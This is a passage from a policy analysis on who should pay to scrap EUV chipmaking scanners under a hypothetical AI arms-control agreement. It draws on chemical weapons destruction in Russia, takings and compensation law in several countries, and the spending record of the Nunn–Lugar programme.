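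Before any chemical weapons funds could be released, Congress required the president to certify that Russia was making reasonable progress on a bilateral destruction agreement, that the two countries had made substantial progress on compliance disputes, and that Russia had declared its chemical weapons fully and accurately. Russian officials complained that they could not plan around money that depended on how the US government judged their behaviour. Opponents then removed funding for the project from the 2000 and 2001 budgets. Some argued that the shells at Shchuch'ye threatened Russia's environment more than American security, while others wanted Russia and Europe to pay more first. By mid-2001, five years into a ten-year promise, the United States had provided about $229 million, or 26% of the promised amount.

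The complaint about Europe had some basis. Smith estimated that donors other than the United States had set aside less than $20 million in total for destroying chemical weapons in Russia. Tucker later counted a German contribution of about $50 million to a smaller plant at Gorny and, for Shchuch'ye, a British promise of $11–12 million, an Italian offer of $7.15 million and a Canadian contract for $250,000. Some of the European offers depended on the United States continuing to lead, while the US Senate would release American money only after Russia and Europe had invested substantially, so each side was waiting for the other. A scanner fund could avoid this by collecting pledges that take effect only once they add up to the full sum.

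Russia acted first, raising its spending on destroying its chemical weapons sixfold in 2001, to about $106 million. This met most of the Senate's demands, but at that rate a $7 billion programme would have taken 66 years, so the increase was worth more as a signal than as funding. Russia had also failed to reimburse the OPCW for inspecting its depots and former production plants, which contributed to a budget crisis there. One useful result of the shortage of money was that Russia cut the planned number of full destruction sites from seven to three, supported by smaller neutralisation units, in the hope of saving 30–50%.

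In June 2002 the leaders of the G8, the group of large industrial countries that then included Russia, launched the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction. They promised to raise up to $20 billion over ten years, half of it from the United States. The four priorities were chemical weapons, retired nuclear submarines, nuclear material and work for former weapons scientists. The United States was already spending around $1 billion a year on such programmes, so its half mostly continued existing work. Initial pledges from the other members came to well under $10 billion. Governments later reported total spending of more than $20 billion, but each donor decided which of its projects to count. Measuring how much the promise itself delivered would require audited figures that separate new money from old.

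Western money nevertheless helped to build the plants. Gorny opened in December 2002 and Shchuch'ye in 2009, thirteen years after the American offer. *Russia & Chemical Weapons Destruction*, from the Indian defence think tank IDSA, puts total American pledges at more than $1 billion and says Western aid declined towards the end of the 2000s as Russia's economy grew. Russia destroyed its last declared weapons in September 2017, ten years after the original deadline. It spent more than $5 billion, according to Russian state media cited in *Russia Destroys Last Chemical Weapons* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017), and its foreign minister credited more than 15 countries with helping. Nobody has independently checked the $5 billion figure, but if it is roughly right, Russia paid most of the cost.

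A government may truthfully say it cannot pay when it signs an agreement, but be able to pay ten years later. If a scanner agreement gave any government a discount because of its finances, negotiators should set a date for reviewing the discount.

The projected cost of destroying America's chemical weapons rose from $1.7 billion in 1985 to $15.7 billion in the late 1990s. A scanner programme should be easier to budget for, because most of the money would go towards machines with known purchase prices, and governments could agree on a fixed sum before work began.

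### Who ought to pay

The main argument for making the possessor pay is about incentives. A holder that pays for destruction has a reason to keep the cost down, and a state that expects others to buy out its arsenal has a reason to build a bigger one. This applies to scanners too, because firms or governments that expected foreign money for every machine might order more before the deal. A cut-off date, after which newly bought machines earn no payment, would mostly solve that problem without making the possessor pay for everything. A second argument is that governments were at fault for choosing to make nerve gas. That doesn't apply to scanners, which chipmakers bought lawfully, often with their governments' encouragement, and used for products that almost everyone buys.

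Making the possessor pay would also mean that Taiwanese taxpayers bear the cost of a measure meant to protect the whole world. Most of the compensation would go to shareholders abroad, because Taiwan's government would be paying TSMC, and foreign investors hold around 70% of TSMC's shares.

Smith argues that the countries threatened by Russia's weapons should pay, in their own interest, to have them dismantled. Russia was unlikely to spend enough by itself, he reasons, because money spent on dismantling earns no return, while money spent on a factory may. Sergei Kiriyenko, the former prime minister who headed Russia's chemical disarmament commission, made a similar point at Shchuch'ye in 2001, when he called the weapons "a common problem".

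Sharing the cost of scrapping scanners can make the deal worthwhile for every country. Suppose that scrapping 100 scanners costs €24 billion, and that the greater safety is worth €100 billion to the world but only €10 billion to the countries that own the machines. If those countries had to pay the whole cost, they would refuse, and everyone would be worse off. But nobody can measure the benefit the way a donor could measure the danger from a leaking shell. Governments that doubt AI is dangerous would claim no benefit, leaving the most worried governments with the largest bills. China could gain more than most from an agreement that scrapped only EUV scanners, because its rivals would lose machines that it was never allowed to buy, but it would be unlikely to accept a bill on those grounds.

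Charging the richest governments has the advantage that they can pay. This is roughly what happened in Russia in the 1990s and in Syria, and the Montreal Protocol's fund for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals, to which the richer members contribute, works similarly. This matters less for scanners, because most of their owners are in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and Japan, which don't need aid to pay for destruction. Ability to pay is more useful here as a ready-made formula for dividing the cost, because governments have already negotiated the UN scale and regularly revise it.

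The argument for charging the supplier is that ASML has already profited from the machines and could profit again if the restrictions ended and fabs reordered. The €24 billion bill equals about two and a half years of ASML's net profit at its 2025 level of about €9.6 billion. The arguments against are that the Dutch government licensed the exports, that fabs and chip designers earned far more from the scanners than ASML did, and that ASML would also lose its service income from every machine scrapped. The CWC doesn't require suppliers to pay, even though foreign companies supplied chemicals and equipment to Iraq's and Libya's weapons programmes.

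A narrower version of supplier responsibility does work. European Union law already makes manufacturers of electrical goods pay to collect and recycle their products at the end of their lives. Applying the same principle to scanners would make ASML pay to dismantle them, which at €5–20 million a machine would come to €0.5–2 billion for 100 machines. ASML could afford that, and it knows better than anyone how to do the work cheaply. The law does not support making a manufacturer compensate owners for the loss of machines that still work.

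The best way to divide the costs therefore depends on what is being paid for. The host government is best placed to pay for verification on its own territory, as under the CWC, and ASML could reasonably contribute to dismantling. The cost of the machines themselves is much larger than either, and the case for pooling it is strongest, because the agreement would take working machines from a few countries for the benefit of many.

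### Three ways to divide €24 billion

Suppose an agreement required the destruction of 100 EUV scanners at €240 million each. Under a split by possession, each government would pay for the scanners on its territory. No public register gives the number in each country, so this example assumes 50 in Taiwan, 30 in South Korea, 15 in the United States and 5 elsewhere, a guess that roughly fits what is known about who has bought them.

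The UN scale for 2025–2027 assigns 22% to the United States, 20% to China, 2.3% to South Korea and 1.3% to the Netherlands. Taiwan is not a UN member and has no share. Each government pays its percentage of €24 billion.

The levy in the third column applies to advanced chips when their designer or manufacturer sells them to a customer, so that each chip counts once. The countries where the sellers are headquartered pay the bill. The invented shares are 60% for the United States, 20% for South Korea, 5% each for Taiwan and China, and 10% for the rest.

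| Payer | By possession | By UN scale | By levy on chip sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | €12.0 billion | nothing | €1.2 billion |
| South Korea | €7.2 billion | €0.6 billion | €4.8 billion |
| United States | €3.6 billion | €5.3 billion | €14.4 billion |
| China | nothing | €4.8 billion | €1.2 billion |
| Netherlands | nothing | €0.3 billion | nothing |
| All others | €1.2 billion | €13.0 billion | €2.4 billion |

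Taiwan would owe anywhere from nothing to €12 billion depending on the formula, so each government would probably argue for the principle that suits it. Under the UN scale, India, assessed at about 1%, would owe around €250 million for machines it never had, and China would pay €4.8 billion to scrap scanners belonging to its competitors' suppliers. China might accept that to get an agreement it wanted, but the UN scale gives it no other reason to.

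Under the UN scale, more than half of the money would come from the countries grouped as "All others". These include Japan and Germany, which have substantial chip industries, but many of the rest make few or no chips and might not join. The CWC adjusts the scale to its own membership, and a smaller coalition could do the same. If only the United States, China, Japan, Germany, South Korea and the Netherlands paid, in proportion to their UN shares, the American share would rise to €9.1 billion and the Chinese share to €8.2 billion.

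Negotiators could also combine formulas. If they allocated half the bill by possession and half by the UN scale, Taiwan would pay €6.0 billion, the United States €4.4 billion, South Korea €3.9 billion and China €2.4 billion. The parties would set the weights through political bargaining, but they could check the figures used to calculate each share.

### Levies on chip sales

A levy would spare finance ministries from paying out of general taxation. The rate needed is:

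rate = bill / (yearly sales × years)

Forecasters expected total world chip sales to reach roughly $1 trillion in 2026. If advanced chips account for €400 billion of sales a year, a 2% levy on them would raise €24 billion in three years. Owners would want their money when they gave up the machines, so a fund would have to borrow first and repay lenders from the levy.

The agreement would also reduce the sales subject to the levy. Scrapping 100 of about 350 EUV scanners would remove 29% of the machines. If sales fell in proportion, to about €285 billion a year, the rate would have to rise to 2.8% to raise the same amount. Sales might fall less, because scarce chips sell for more. Scarcity also affects who pays. When factories are sold out, sellers already charge as much as buyers will pay, so a levy comes mostly out of sellers' profits. When factories have spare capacity, sellers can cut output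 and pass more of the levy on to buyers.

The United States has tried something close to a levy. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to license sales of certain AI chips to China if the chip designers Nvidia and AMD handed over 15% of the revenue. Lawyers quickly pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that export-control law forbids charging fees for licences. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the administration imposed the charge as a 25% import tariff on such chips, which would pass through the United States on their way to China.

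Neither share had raised much by early 2026. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips, and Nvidia's sales of the H20, the model covered by the 15% deal, were about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025. AMD reported about $390 million of sales to China of its equivalent chip in the last three months of 2025. A 15% share of those sales would be about $66 million, less than 0.3% of the €24 billion bill, and it is unclear how much the companies paid. In February 2026 Nvidia said it had not yet earned any revenue from H200 sales to China.

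A government that controls export licences can evidently get companies to agree within weeks to give it a share of their revenue. Collecting the money is harder, because the buyers' government can stop the purchases. A levy written into an agreement that both the United States and China had signed would avoid that problem. A tax on all sales would avoid the US constitutional ban on taxing exports, but Congress would have to pass it.

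The American shares were also meant for the US Treasury, which had no obligation to spend them on arms control. A dedicated levy would need a rule sending the money to the scrapping fund, and it would need to end once the fund had paid the owners and its lenders. Without an end date, governments would come to depend on income that grows with chip sales and would have a reason to resist the agreement's limits on AI chips.

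## Checking whether the owner has a legal right to compensation

However governments split the cost, the owner of a scanner may already have a legal right to payment from the government that orders its destruction. An international agreement doesn't cancel that right by itself. In the United States, for example, a treaty cannot override the Constitution. An owner who could win €1.7 billion in court has little reason to accept €800 million from a fund, so any offer needs to at least match the likely court award.

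### Taking a machine or restricting its use

Under the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, the government owes compensation almost automatically if it takes an owner's property. If it only restricts what the owner may do with the property, courts apply a looser test from a 1978 case about the railway company Penn Central, and owners usually lose. Courts weigh how much the owner loses, how far the rule upsets the expectations on which the owner invested, and the character of the government's action.

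The automatic rule covers machines as well as land. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), about a price-support scheme that required raisin growers to hand over 47% of their 2002–2003 crop without payment. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, plus a penalty of just over $200,000. The Court cancelled both charges, holding that the government must pay when it takes a car just as when it takes a home.

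The justices also accepted that a limit on raisin production need not be an automatic taking, even if it costs a grower as much as handing over raisins would. Courts would probably be as lenient with a cap on a fab's output, or with the production halt that Scher and colleagues propose for plants that inspectors cannot monitor. An order to surrender or destroy a scanner looks much more like the demand for raisins. A government short of money would therefore have a legal reason to seal scanners instead of scrapping them, especially if the sealing is temporary. In 2002 the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month building freeze around Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking.

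A government might also argue that fab owners agreed to the scheme by choosing to sell chips. A similar argument about growers who chose to sell raisins failed in the raisin case. The justices said selling an ordinary product is not a benefit that the government can grant in exchange for property, though they had earlier treated a licence to sell pesticides as one. A government would struggle to make scrapping scanners a condition of selling phone chips, but it might have more success attaching that condition to a licence to export AI chips.

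The government also argued that holding back part of the crop raised the price of the rest, so that growers lost little or nothing. Three justices wanted a lower court to consider this, but the majority refused. If the example fab had to scrap three of its ten scanners under an agreement and chips became scarcer, the other seven would earn more. The ruling makes it hard to deduct that gain from the owner's compensation.

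### Banning a dangerous thing

A government can ban some dangerous goods without paying their owners. Harvard Law School's *Takings clause applies to physical seizure of personal property* (2015), a commentary on the raisin case, gives heroin as an example. A government that feared superintelligence might argue that scanners are also dangerous goods of this kind. The closest modern test of that argument concerns rifle attachments.

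Bump stocks let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. After a gunman used them to kill 58 people in Las Vegas in 2017, the federal firearms agency, the ATF, ruled that the existing ban on machine guns covered them. It gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender them, without payment. Owners sued in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large money claims against the US government. The court dismissed the case in 2019 because governments need not pay for "contraband or noxious goods", according to the same court's 2025 opinion in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*.

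In 2021 the appeal court gave a narrower reason. It held that the machine-gun ban and the agency's power to interpret it had always limited the owners' title, according to Justia's summary of the ruling, *McCutchen v. United States* (2021). Judge Evan Wallach agreed with the result but rejected this reasoning, the Fed Circuit Blog reported.

In 2024 the Supreme Court struck down the ATF's rule, ruling that bump stocks are not machine guns, and the owners revived their claims. The government argued that it had seized nothing and had only told owners to destroy their own property. The Court of Federal Claims rejected this argument in May 2025, writing that "a legal requirement is sufficient" (quoted in *CFC allegation that govt ordered destruction of bump stocks pleaded physical takings*, 2025, a post on a property lawyer's blog). In June 2026 a judge of the same court allowed the main manufacturer,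 Slide Fire, to sue over more than 85,000 destroyed bump stocks (Smith, 2026, *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*). Slide Fire values them at $350 to $1,200 each, or about $30 million to $102 million in total. The court has not awarded anything yet.

A scanner owner's claim is closer to the revived claims than to the ones that failed. The 2021 ruling depended on a ban that was already law, and no American law forbids a chipmaker from owning a scanner. If Congress passed an act making every scanner bought from then on liable to destruction, later buyers would have a weak claim, which gives a cut-off date some legal support.

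The argument about dangerous goods is harder to dismiss, because the appeal court did not decide it and two older cases help the government. In 1887 the Supreme Court held that Kansas owed nothing to a brewer whose brewery lost most of its value when the state banned alcohol. In 1928 it upheld a Virginia order to cut down cedar trees that carried a disease harmful to apple orchards, although the state paid nothing for the trees. But the brewer kept his building and the tree owner kept the timber, while scrapping a scanner would leave its owner with little more than scrap metal. A scanner also prints phone chips, which nobody considers dangerous. An American court would probably order payment for a scrapped scanner, though no earlier case is similar enough to make that certain.

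*Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (Thacker, 2020) supports the government. The appeals court upheld Maryland's own ban on bump stocks, by two votes to one, because the ban did not make owners hand them over to anyone. The owners had argued only that the ban was an automatic taking, so the judges did not apply the looser test, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. A government could likewise ban possession of scanners without ordering their destruction. But other parties to the agreement would want proof that the machines were gone, and an order to provide that proof would resemble the ATF's order.

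Smith also let Slide Fire claim what it had spent on destruction, but only because the ATF's rule was unlawful. Under a valid statute, the owner might have to pay for dismantling unless the agreement covered the cost. He let the company claim for ten patents that the rule had made useless. That could matter to ASML if an agreement banned EUV scanners outright, but scrapping 100 of them would leave its patents valuable. When Congress banned machine guns in 1986, it let existing owners keep theirs, and Smith says one reason was to avoid a large compensation bill.

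### Destruction in an emergency

The strongest precedent against payment comes from war. In December 1941, as Japanese forces approached Manila, the US Army demolished the oil terminals there that belonged to Caltex and other companies. According to Casebriefsco's *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc*, Washington later paid for the fuel and transport equipment that the Army had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals. The US Supreme Court ruled, seven to two, that the government owed nothing for them. Its opinion, *United States v. Caltex, Inc* (1952), limits this to property destroyed "to prevent its imminent capture and use by an advancing enemy".

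The Army wanted to keep a useful facility from doing harm in other hands, which resembles the purpose of a scrapping agreement. But governments would negotiate an agreement over months or years, which leaves time to arrange payment. The ruling would help a government that blew up a fab as an invasion fleet approached. It might also help one that shut fabs overnight because it believed a dangerous AI system was days away.

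### Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Europe and China

Most scanners are outside the United States, and the law in the main host countries also favours payment, to differing degrees. South Korea's constitution is the clearest, requiring just compensation when the state expropriates, uses or restricts private property for a public need. A Korean fab owner might therefore have a claim even if a scanner were sealed rather than scrapped.

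Taiwan's constitution protects property but has no detailed rule on compensation. Since the 1990s, its constitutional court has addressed compensation through the idea of a "special sacrifice", a burden that a few owners bear for everyone's benefit. The idea fits TSMC's position under an agreement to scrap scanners very well, although the court developed it mainly in disputes over land.

Japan's constitution also promises just compensation, and the country's Supreme Court held in 1968 that owners can claim directly under the constitution when a statute does not mention payment. But in 1953 the court accepted post-war land reform payments to landlords that were far below what the land would have sold for on a free market.

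In the European Union, the Charter of Fundamental Rights requires fair compensation, paid in good time, when the state deprives people of possessions. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, has allowed governments to pay less than full market value when they pursue important public aims. In 2003 the EU's highest court held that member states did not have to compensate fish farmers who had to destroy infected stock, partly because disease is a normal risk of fish farming. A chipmaker could argue that losing its scanners to a treaty is not a normal risk of making chips.

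China's constitution has required compensation since 2004 when the state takes private property, and its Foreign Investment Law entitles foreign investors to "fair and reasonable" payment. But Chinese courts would be unlikely to overrule the government on a matter of national security, and state funds own large stakes in SMIC and other chipmakers. A Chinese fab's payment would therefore depend much more on the government's wishes than on a court award.

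### Foreign owners

Foreign owners may also be able to claim compensation under an investment treaty. Thousands of these treaties let an investor from one country take another country's government to international arbitration if it expropriates the investment without paying. Treaties between China and South Korea cover Samsung's fabs in China, and the US–Korea trade agreement covers its factory in Texas. No such treaty covers TSMC's scanners in Arizona, so TSMC would have to rely on the Takings Clause.

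Under the police powers exception, which arbitrators accept, a government does not have to compensate companies for losses caused by regulation that protects the public, provided it acts in good faith and proportionately and does not single out foreigners. The best-known example is *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016). Uruguay had limited each cigarette brand to a single variety and required health warnings over 80% of the packet. Philip Morris, which had to withdraw several products, claimed that the country had expropriated its brands. The tribunal rejected the claim because it found that the rules were a valid use of police powers and that the company still had a substantial business in Uruguay. It ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs.

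Philip Morris kept most of its business in Uruguay. A fab that lost only three of its ten EUV scanners would be in a similar position, but one that lost all of them could not continue in the same way. Uruguay could also rely on decades of evidence that smoking kills and on a World Health Organization treaty, whereas experts disagree about whether AI is dangerous enough to justify scrapping scanners. The US–Korea agreement adds to the uncertainty. It says that non-discriminatory rules protecting public safety are not indirect expropriation except in rare circumstances, such as when a measure is extremely severe.

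A host government could lose the exception by scrapping unevenly, for example if China destroyed Samsung's immersion scanners and spared SMIC's. Governments that sign a scrapping agreement could also agree that owners who take the agreed payment cannot go to arbitration.

### What a court would award

American courts normally award market value at the time of the taking, meaning what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. They don't normally award profits the owner would have made. In 1925 the Supreme Court denied a family compensation for the canning business they lost when the government took their farmland, although the government had paid for the land.

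Used EUV scanners are rarely traded, so a court would probably start from the price of a new machine and deduct for age. The example fab's scanners have seven of their ten useful years left, so 70% of their €2.4 billion replacement value is about €1.7 billion. If the court also accepted that seven new machines would do the work of the ten, the figure would fall to about €1.2 billion. The owner would argue that a working scanner is worth at least as much as a new one while ASML is sold out, which would bring the figure back to €2.4 billion. All of these awards would be well above the book value of €0.8 billion, so a fund that offered book value would risk a lawsuit.

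It is harder to say whether the owner has a right to compensation for the idle tools. When the government takes part of a piece of land, American courts add any fall in the value of the rest to the compensation, and a fab owner could ask for the same treatment. With 70% of their life left, the example fab's €6 billion of other tools would be worth about €4.2 billion in place but only about €2 billion if sold, so the owner could claim a further €2.2 billion. It is unclear whether a court would treat a scanner and the tools around it as one property, as it would a single plot of land.

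Arbitrators under investment treaties also start from market value, but for a profitable business they often calculate it from expected profits. If a foreign owner persuaded them that losing its scanners meant losing the whole fab, the award could approach €7.7 billion, which is the fab's income value minus the proceeds from selling its other tools. A Korean-owned fab might then receive several times as much as a local competitor with the same machines.

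Two legal rules also favour valuing the scanners as of a date before the talks become public. In a 1943 case cited in the raisin ruling, the US Supreme Court disregarded a rise in land prices caused by speculation about what the government would have to pay. Many investment treaties likewise disregard changes in value after news of an expropriation gets out.

### Payment by statute

A government can also put a payment scheme into the law that orders destruction. The laws that implement the Chemical Weapons Convention offer little guidance on this, because states owned nearly all the weapons and production plants. These laws mostly subjected private chemical companies to declarations, inspections and limits on certain chemicals, and the factories stayed open. However, the American implementing act of 1998 lets owners bring a claim in the Court of Federal Claims if inspectors or officials take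 their property without compensation. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 lets owners ask a court for compensation in limited circumstances after the state destroys their equipment.

Britain's handgun ban is a better model. After a gunman killed sixteen children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane in 1996, Parliament banned almost all private handguns in two acts passed in 1997. Owners had bought the guns legally, and the first act required the government to pay for those they surrendered. An owner could take a flat £150 for each larger-calibre gun, the price on a published list, or an individual valuation. Owners handed in about 162,000 guns and received roughly £90 million, or around £550 per gun including ammunition and accessories. They qualified only if they had owned the gun, or agreed to buy it, by 16 October 1996, the day the government announced the ban.

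The scheme paid for guns and equipment but not for the business that dealers lost. Several dealers challenged this at the European Court of Human Rights, which rejected their complaints in 2000. The court treated the value of their lost trade as future income, which the right to property does not protect. On that reasoning, a European fab could claim for its scanners but not for the profits it expected to make with them. A scanner scheme could use a similar price list, with one price for each model and year of manufacture, and value upgraded machines individually.

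## Paying for the dismantling work: how Nunn–Lugar money was spent

Britain could destroy surrendered handguns cheaply, so almost all the money it spent went to their owners. A ballistic missile costs far more to destroy safely, and so would a scanner, because the work needs skilled crews, special equipment and somewhere to put the waste. The Nunn–Lugar programme paid for such work in the former Soviet Union for two decades. Most of the spending achieved what Congress intended, but nearly $200 million went on two projects that destroyed nothing.

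### From the law to the first contract

Congress passed the Nunn–Lugar law in November 1991, three months after a failed coup in Moscow. The Soviet Union was breaking up and leaving nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The law let the US Defense Department move up to $400 million out of its other accounts to pay for the dismantling work. The Senate approved it by 86 votes to 8, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (updated 2012). Supporters said the defence budget should pay because the aid protected Americans. Opponents called it foreign aid and wanted the money spent on American forces.

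According to *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (Woolf 2001), the president had to certify each year that every recipient was "committed to" six things. These were investing substantially in destroying its own weapons, forgoing military modernisation beyond its legitimate defence needs, keeping material from destroyed warheads out of new ones, helping the United States verify the destruction, complying with arms-control agreements and respecting human rights.

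The words "committed to" made these conditions easy to meet, because a president could rely on what a country's leaders promised. The Clinton administration certified Russia every year through fiscal 1997, despite the war in Chechnya and open questions about Russia's chemical and biological weapons. Belarus lost its certification for fiscal 1998 over human rights abuses. Russia lost certification for fiscal 2002, partly because Washington doubted its declaration of chemical weapons. Congress had set further conditions for the chemical weapons plant at Shchuch'ye, but it let the president waive them for one year from 2002 and kept extending that power through 2011. Washington had good reason to be lenient, because a donor that stops paying also stops the destruction it wanted.

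Congress put no figure on the "substantial" investment it expected from recipients. It instead tried to limit spending on individual projects, with mixed results. The United States was helping Russia build a secure store at Mayak, in the Urals, for plutonium from dismantled warheads. American officials planned to contribute no more than $275 million, but Russia did not agree to that figure and failed to pay its own share. Congress then barred the use of 1998 money for the store until the two governments settled the total American cost. By 2001 it had still appropriated $387 million for construction, 41% more than the planned limit.

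Before it could spend money in a country, the United States needed an "umbrella agreement" with that country's government. These agreements gave American staff legal immunities, set the customs and tax rules for the aid, and let the Pentagon examine how the recipient used it. Russia signed in June 1992, Belarus in October 1992, Ukraine in October 1993 and Kazakhstan in December 1993. Russia also accepted nearly all the liability for accidents during the work. Ministries then signed further agreements specifying the equipment, services and maximum sums for each group of projects.

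The Pentagon next had to give Congress at least 15 days' notice before committing money to a project. It could then sign contracts, mostly with American firms, which it paid as the work progressed. The process took much longer than Congress had expected. The first Bush administration, which had not wanted the programme, spent less than $30 million in the first year. After three years the Pentagon had spent only about a tenth of the $1.2 billion available, and its authority to spend $329 million had expired. By January 2001 it had still paid out only $1.96 billion of the $3.14 billion in projects it had notified Congress about.

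Scrapping scanners quickly would require settling tax, liability and access in the main agreement. Nunn–Lugar was not working in all four countries until two years after the law passed, because it needed four separate negotiations on those subjects.

### Equipment and services instead of cash

Senator Nunn told the Senate in 1996 that the Russians were getting equipment and know-how for a specific purpose, not cash. Early deliveries included bulletproof blankets to protect warheads on trains, secure containers and better railway cars. Russian wishes shaped the list, though not very systematically. Woolf quotes a critic, Heather Wilson, who wrote that American officials had gathered much of it from cocktail-party conversation with the Russian delegation.

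*Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how the Pentagon went from buying tools to paying for labour as well. In 1992 the Pentagon mainly bought cranes, cutting tools and vehicles. Later it hired American contractors to help dismantle the missiles, and from 2001 five large firms carried out most projects with teams of subcontractors.

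Giving equipment instead of cash limits theft, but the recipient still has to use it. The Pentagon bought 123 kilometres of fencing for Russian warhead stores, and the Russian defence ministry insisted on putting it up itself. Years later, the ministry had reportedly made little progress. American staff also tested alarm systems but could not install them, because the ministry kept them out of the stores until the two governments reached an access agreement in 2003.

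On-site audits were supposed to catch such problems. In Russia's missile projects, American auditors had to give 30 days' written notice and could make at most three visits a year, covering no more than two sites at once. They also had no equipment for safely opening containers for rocket fuel, so they compared serial numbers with a list and noted each container's condition, and Russian officials told them what was inside.

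The Pentagon gradually moved towards paying for results. From the late 1990s it hired Russian shipyards directly to cut up submarines and paid them a fixed price for each completed stage. The United States and Ukraine could not agree on how to destroy the motors of SS-24 missiles, so Ukraine financed its own plant for washing out the solid fuel. The United States paid to store the motors and bought each casing once Ukraine had emptied it. This arrangement was close to a fee per item, which suits scanners well because an inspector can count mirrors and light sources as easily as rocket casings.

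### What the money bought

Congress authorised about $8.8 billion for the Defense Department's programme between fiscal 1992 and 2012, an average of roughly $420 million a year. The yearly amount stayed between $300 million and $525 million. The Energy and State Departments ran related programmes to guard nuclear material and find civilian work for weapons scientists. These programmes brought the total above $13 billion.

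Just over half of the money paid out by January 2001 was spent on destroying weapons. About a quarter went on storing and transporting warheads and nuclear material safely, and 15% on grants for scientists, the conversion of arms factories and contacts between armed forces. From 1996 Congress banned spending on housing for retired officers, and later on cleaning up old bases, retraining workers and converting arms factories. Defence Secretary William Perry had defended the housing because some of the new states could not legally discharge officers who had no homes to go to, but some members of Congress said that American veterans needed the houses more. If foreign legislatures help pay to scrap scanners, they will probably also be reluctant to support laid-off fab workers.

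By about 2012 the Pentagon credited the programme with helping to eliminate 768 land-based missiles, 651 submarine-launched missiles and 155 heavy bombers, and to deactivate more than 7,500 warheads. A scorecard kept by Senator Lugar's office also listed roughly 500 missile silos and 33 submarines. Dividing the programme's spending by the number of items gives approximate unit costs.

| Item | Money | Number | Cost each |
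|---|---|---|---|
| Missile or heavy bomber eliminated, all four countries | $2.4 billion | 1,574 | $1.5 million |
| Missile removed from Kazakhstan, mainly for destroying its silo | $65 million | 104 | $0.6 million |
| Trainload of warheads moved to storage or dismantling, 2011 | $45 million | 48 | $0.9 million |
| Space at Mayak for the material from one warhead | $402 million | 25,000 | $16,000 |
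| Container for warhead material | $82 million | 26,000 | $3,200 |

The first figure covers silos, mobile launchers and submarines as well as the missiles they held, so scrapping a missile alone cost less. It also includes the two failed projects, without which it would be about $1.4 million. The Mayak figure is based on a full store, and Russia began putting material there only in 2006.

A more serious problem is that some of these weapons would have been scrapped without American aid. Russia had begun eliminating missiles under the START treaty before much aid arrived, and the Clinton administration did not dispute that Russia could probably have met its obligations without help. In 1995 GAO found that the destruction projects had so far had limited practical effect. The administration replied that American help made the work faster and safer, and that the promise of aid mattered to leaders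 in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. If half of the missiles and bombers would have been scrapped anyway, each one eliminated because of the aid cost about $3 million.

The warhead count also needs care, because a deactivated warhead has only been removed from its missile. By 2001 the programme had not verified the dismantling of a single warhead. It had never set out to, because Russia insisted on doing that work itself. Scanners crated up in a warehouse would be in a similar condition, so if an agreement counted machines "removed from service", the parties could report steady progress while every machine still worked.

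### Krasnoyarsk and Votkinsk

Many Soviet missiles used heptyl, a poisonous liquid fuel, and Russia needed somewhere to put it before scrapping them. Russia asked for help with 30,000 tonnes. The Pentagon first offered mobile incinerators, but in 1994 it decided to convert the fuel into a saleable product instead. In 1995 it hired the American company Thiokol to build a plant at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that would turn the heptyl into industrial solvent. It later added to the contract infrastructure that Russia had initially agreed to finance. When the plant was ready for testing in January 2002, the Pentagon discovered that Russia had almost no heptyl left because it had used the fuel in space rockets.

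The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Liquid Propellant Disposition Project* (2002) reports that the United States had spent $95.5 million on the heptyl plant and on designing two smaller plants for amyl, the chemical that makes heptyl burn. At least another $41.7 million had gone to railway cars, containers and transport.

The United States had helped create the demand that used up the fuel by signing an agreement in September 1993 that let Russia sell satellite launches to foreign customers. Between 1995 and mid-2002 Russia launched 102 heptyl-fuelled rockets, which used about 12,500 tonnes of heptyl, and engine tests used some as well. Russian officials had said as early as December 1992 that they would use some missile fuel for launches, but they put the amount at 3,000 tonnes. The Pentagon never listed the use of fuel for launches as a risk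 in its project plans.

The written agreement set out what the United States would supply, but it did not oblige Russia to deliver any heptyl. It provided no remedy if Russia did not deliver, and gave American staff no right to measure what was in the tanks. The Pentagon was also dealing with the wrong part of the Russian government, the space agency. The defence ministry owned the fuel and was selling it to the company that made the rockets. In a May 2002 letter, a space agency official wrote that "it was very difficult for Russia to inform you properly" without harming its plans to eliminate missiles, which were supposed to keep the plant busy.

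In February 2003 the Pentagon decided to dismantle the plant and sell what it could, according to *U.S.-Russian Cooperative Threat Reduction and Non-Proliferation Programs* (Steensma 2003), the auditor's testimony to the House of Representatives. Officials had estimated that the valuable parts would sell for about $3 million. Keeping the idle plant safe had cost more than $197,000 a month. The United States lost money, but the missiles' fuel was gone and no longer a danger.

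A government could make the same mistake with scanners by promising to destroy machines that belong to a private chipmaker. The chipmaker could keep using them, or sell them, while the donor paid for preparations. Scanners are worth far more than used rocket fuel, so the temptation would be greater. The chipmaker should therefore sign the contract itself and give up control of the machines before the donor spends much on dismantling them.

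The other failure concerned solid rocket fuel. In April 1997 the Pentagon hired Lockheed Martin for $52.4 million to build a plant that would burn the fuel out of 916 missile motors inside a closed chamber, so that the smoke would not escape. The plant was planned for Perm, but in 1998 the two governments moved it to Votkinsk, in Russia's Udmurt Republic, because of environmental worries in Perm. The plant met opposition in Votkinsk too, and in January 2003 Russian officials told the Pentagon that they could not provide the land.

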